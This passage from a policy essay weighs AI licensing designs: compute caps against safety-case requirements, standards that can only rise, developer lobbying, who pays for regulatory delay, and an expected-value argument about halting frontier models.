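| Shared testing | Some published tests and METR's joint report | Legal permission, and private tests |
| Duty to review the standard | Companies revise their own frameworks when they choose | A public timetable that developers do not control |

### When nobody knows whether the standard can be met

Legislators could avoid the question of proof by limiting computing power. But developers could do nothing to lift such a limit, so they would gain little from safety research. CyberScoop reports that Amodei is open to such limits but prefers to block new models until their safeguards are ready, because this approach rewards companies for building safer technology.

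The AI Futures Project sees the same advantage in capping each company's risk. A company could then move faster by choosing a safer but more expensive design, or by withdrawing a model that misbehaved. However, someone has to estimate the risk, and bias in an estimate is hard to prove. A limit on computing power binds every company equally, and cheating on it is easier to detect. A condition that rewards research therefore depends more on an honest judge, which is a serious drawback in a country where the government has just blocked one developer's models under unpublished criteria.

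The regulator can start from a standard that a developer has already met. ARI would let regulators raise the minimum when a company demonstrates a stronger safeguard, without limiting them to what companies have already done. Raising the minimum this way could discourage companies from demonstrating stronger safeguards, as Popp warned about pollution standards, so it would help if outside researchers also looked for them.

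When a law sets a standard that nobody has yet met, it should say what happens if nobody does. A legislature that promises both a maximum risk and a maximum delay may be unable to keep both promises, as in Gan's model, and would then have to choose between them while companies were losing money. If the government's reply lists the missing evidence, as the Swiss government's did in 1988, researchers at least know what to look for.

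### How "safe" can lose its meaning

Developers also try to influence the rules before they take effect. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in several states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require.

A legislature can make "safe" harder to weaken by defining the harm in deaths or dollars. Google DeepMind has said that society, not the company, should decide what counts as severe harm. ARI would also write the list of dangers into the law and let regulators add to it but not remove anything. The list includes large-scale manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risks that OpenAI dropped from its own framework in 2025. Regulators would review the standards on a fixed timetable and could replace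 a technical rule with a cheaper one, but could not lower the level of protection.

If the minimum can only rise, setting it too high early on would be hard to undo. ARI would address this by ending the whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renews it, but that also gives developers a date to lobby towards.

### Who pays for the delay

If work stops while the agency considers the evidence, the developer bears most of the direct cost, so it has a good reason to submit clear evidence early. The agency loses nothing by being slow, just as the US Department of Energy did not pay for its own delay over spent nuclear fuel. Making the agency refund its fees when decisions are late would give it a reason to hurry, but would also take money from an agency that might be late because it had too few examiners.

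The AI Futures Project describes a pause in which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. The companies could keep earning, unlike the owner of a finished Swedish reactor that was not allowed to start. That income would reduce the pressure on companies to do safety research, but also the pressure on officials to accept inadequate research.

Delay also harms people outside the companies. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and if AI speeds up medicine, a delay will leave some patients in the same position. No proposal compensates them.

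### An unmet condition as a success

Supporters of a halt judge a licence condition by the danger it prevents, not by the research that follows. If the danger is extreme and nobody can show that a system is safe, they see an unmet condition as a success because it blocks the system. The campaign group ControlAI, for example, wants a licensing system that would prohibit superintelligence and allow other systems only with a robust safety case for their dangerous abilities.

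Suppose a safe model would bring a benefit of 1 and an unsafe one would cause a loss of 99. Approving a model is worthwhile only if the chance that it is safe is above 99 per cent. If the best evidence leaves a 5 per cent chance of disaster, approval has an expected value of 0.95 minus 4.95, or −4, so refusing is better. The developer's effort changes this decision only if it reduces the doubt.

Frances Kelsey's requests for more data on thalidomide kept the drug off the US market, which was a clear success even though they led to no safer version of it. But the law at the time restricted only sales, so American patients still received the drug in a trial. Similarly, a halt that covered only the release of AI models would not restrict how companies used them internally.

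The calculation assumes that refusing a licence prevents the danger. If a foreign rival would build the same system anyway, refusal at home mainly changes who builds it. Amodei gives this as one reason he considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Supporters of an international treaty also recognise this problem, so they do not want one country to halt alone.

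A halt could also last longer than necessary if it stopped the research needed to end it. In the example above, research that cut the chance of disaster from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would raise the expected value of approval from −4 to 0.5. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, whereas today's models can teach them a great deal. On that view, a government that wants a halt should keep existing models available to safety researchers and pay for their work, because a developer that expects never to get a licence has little reason to do either.
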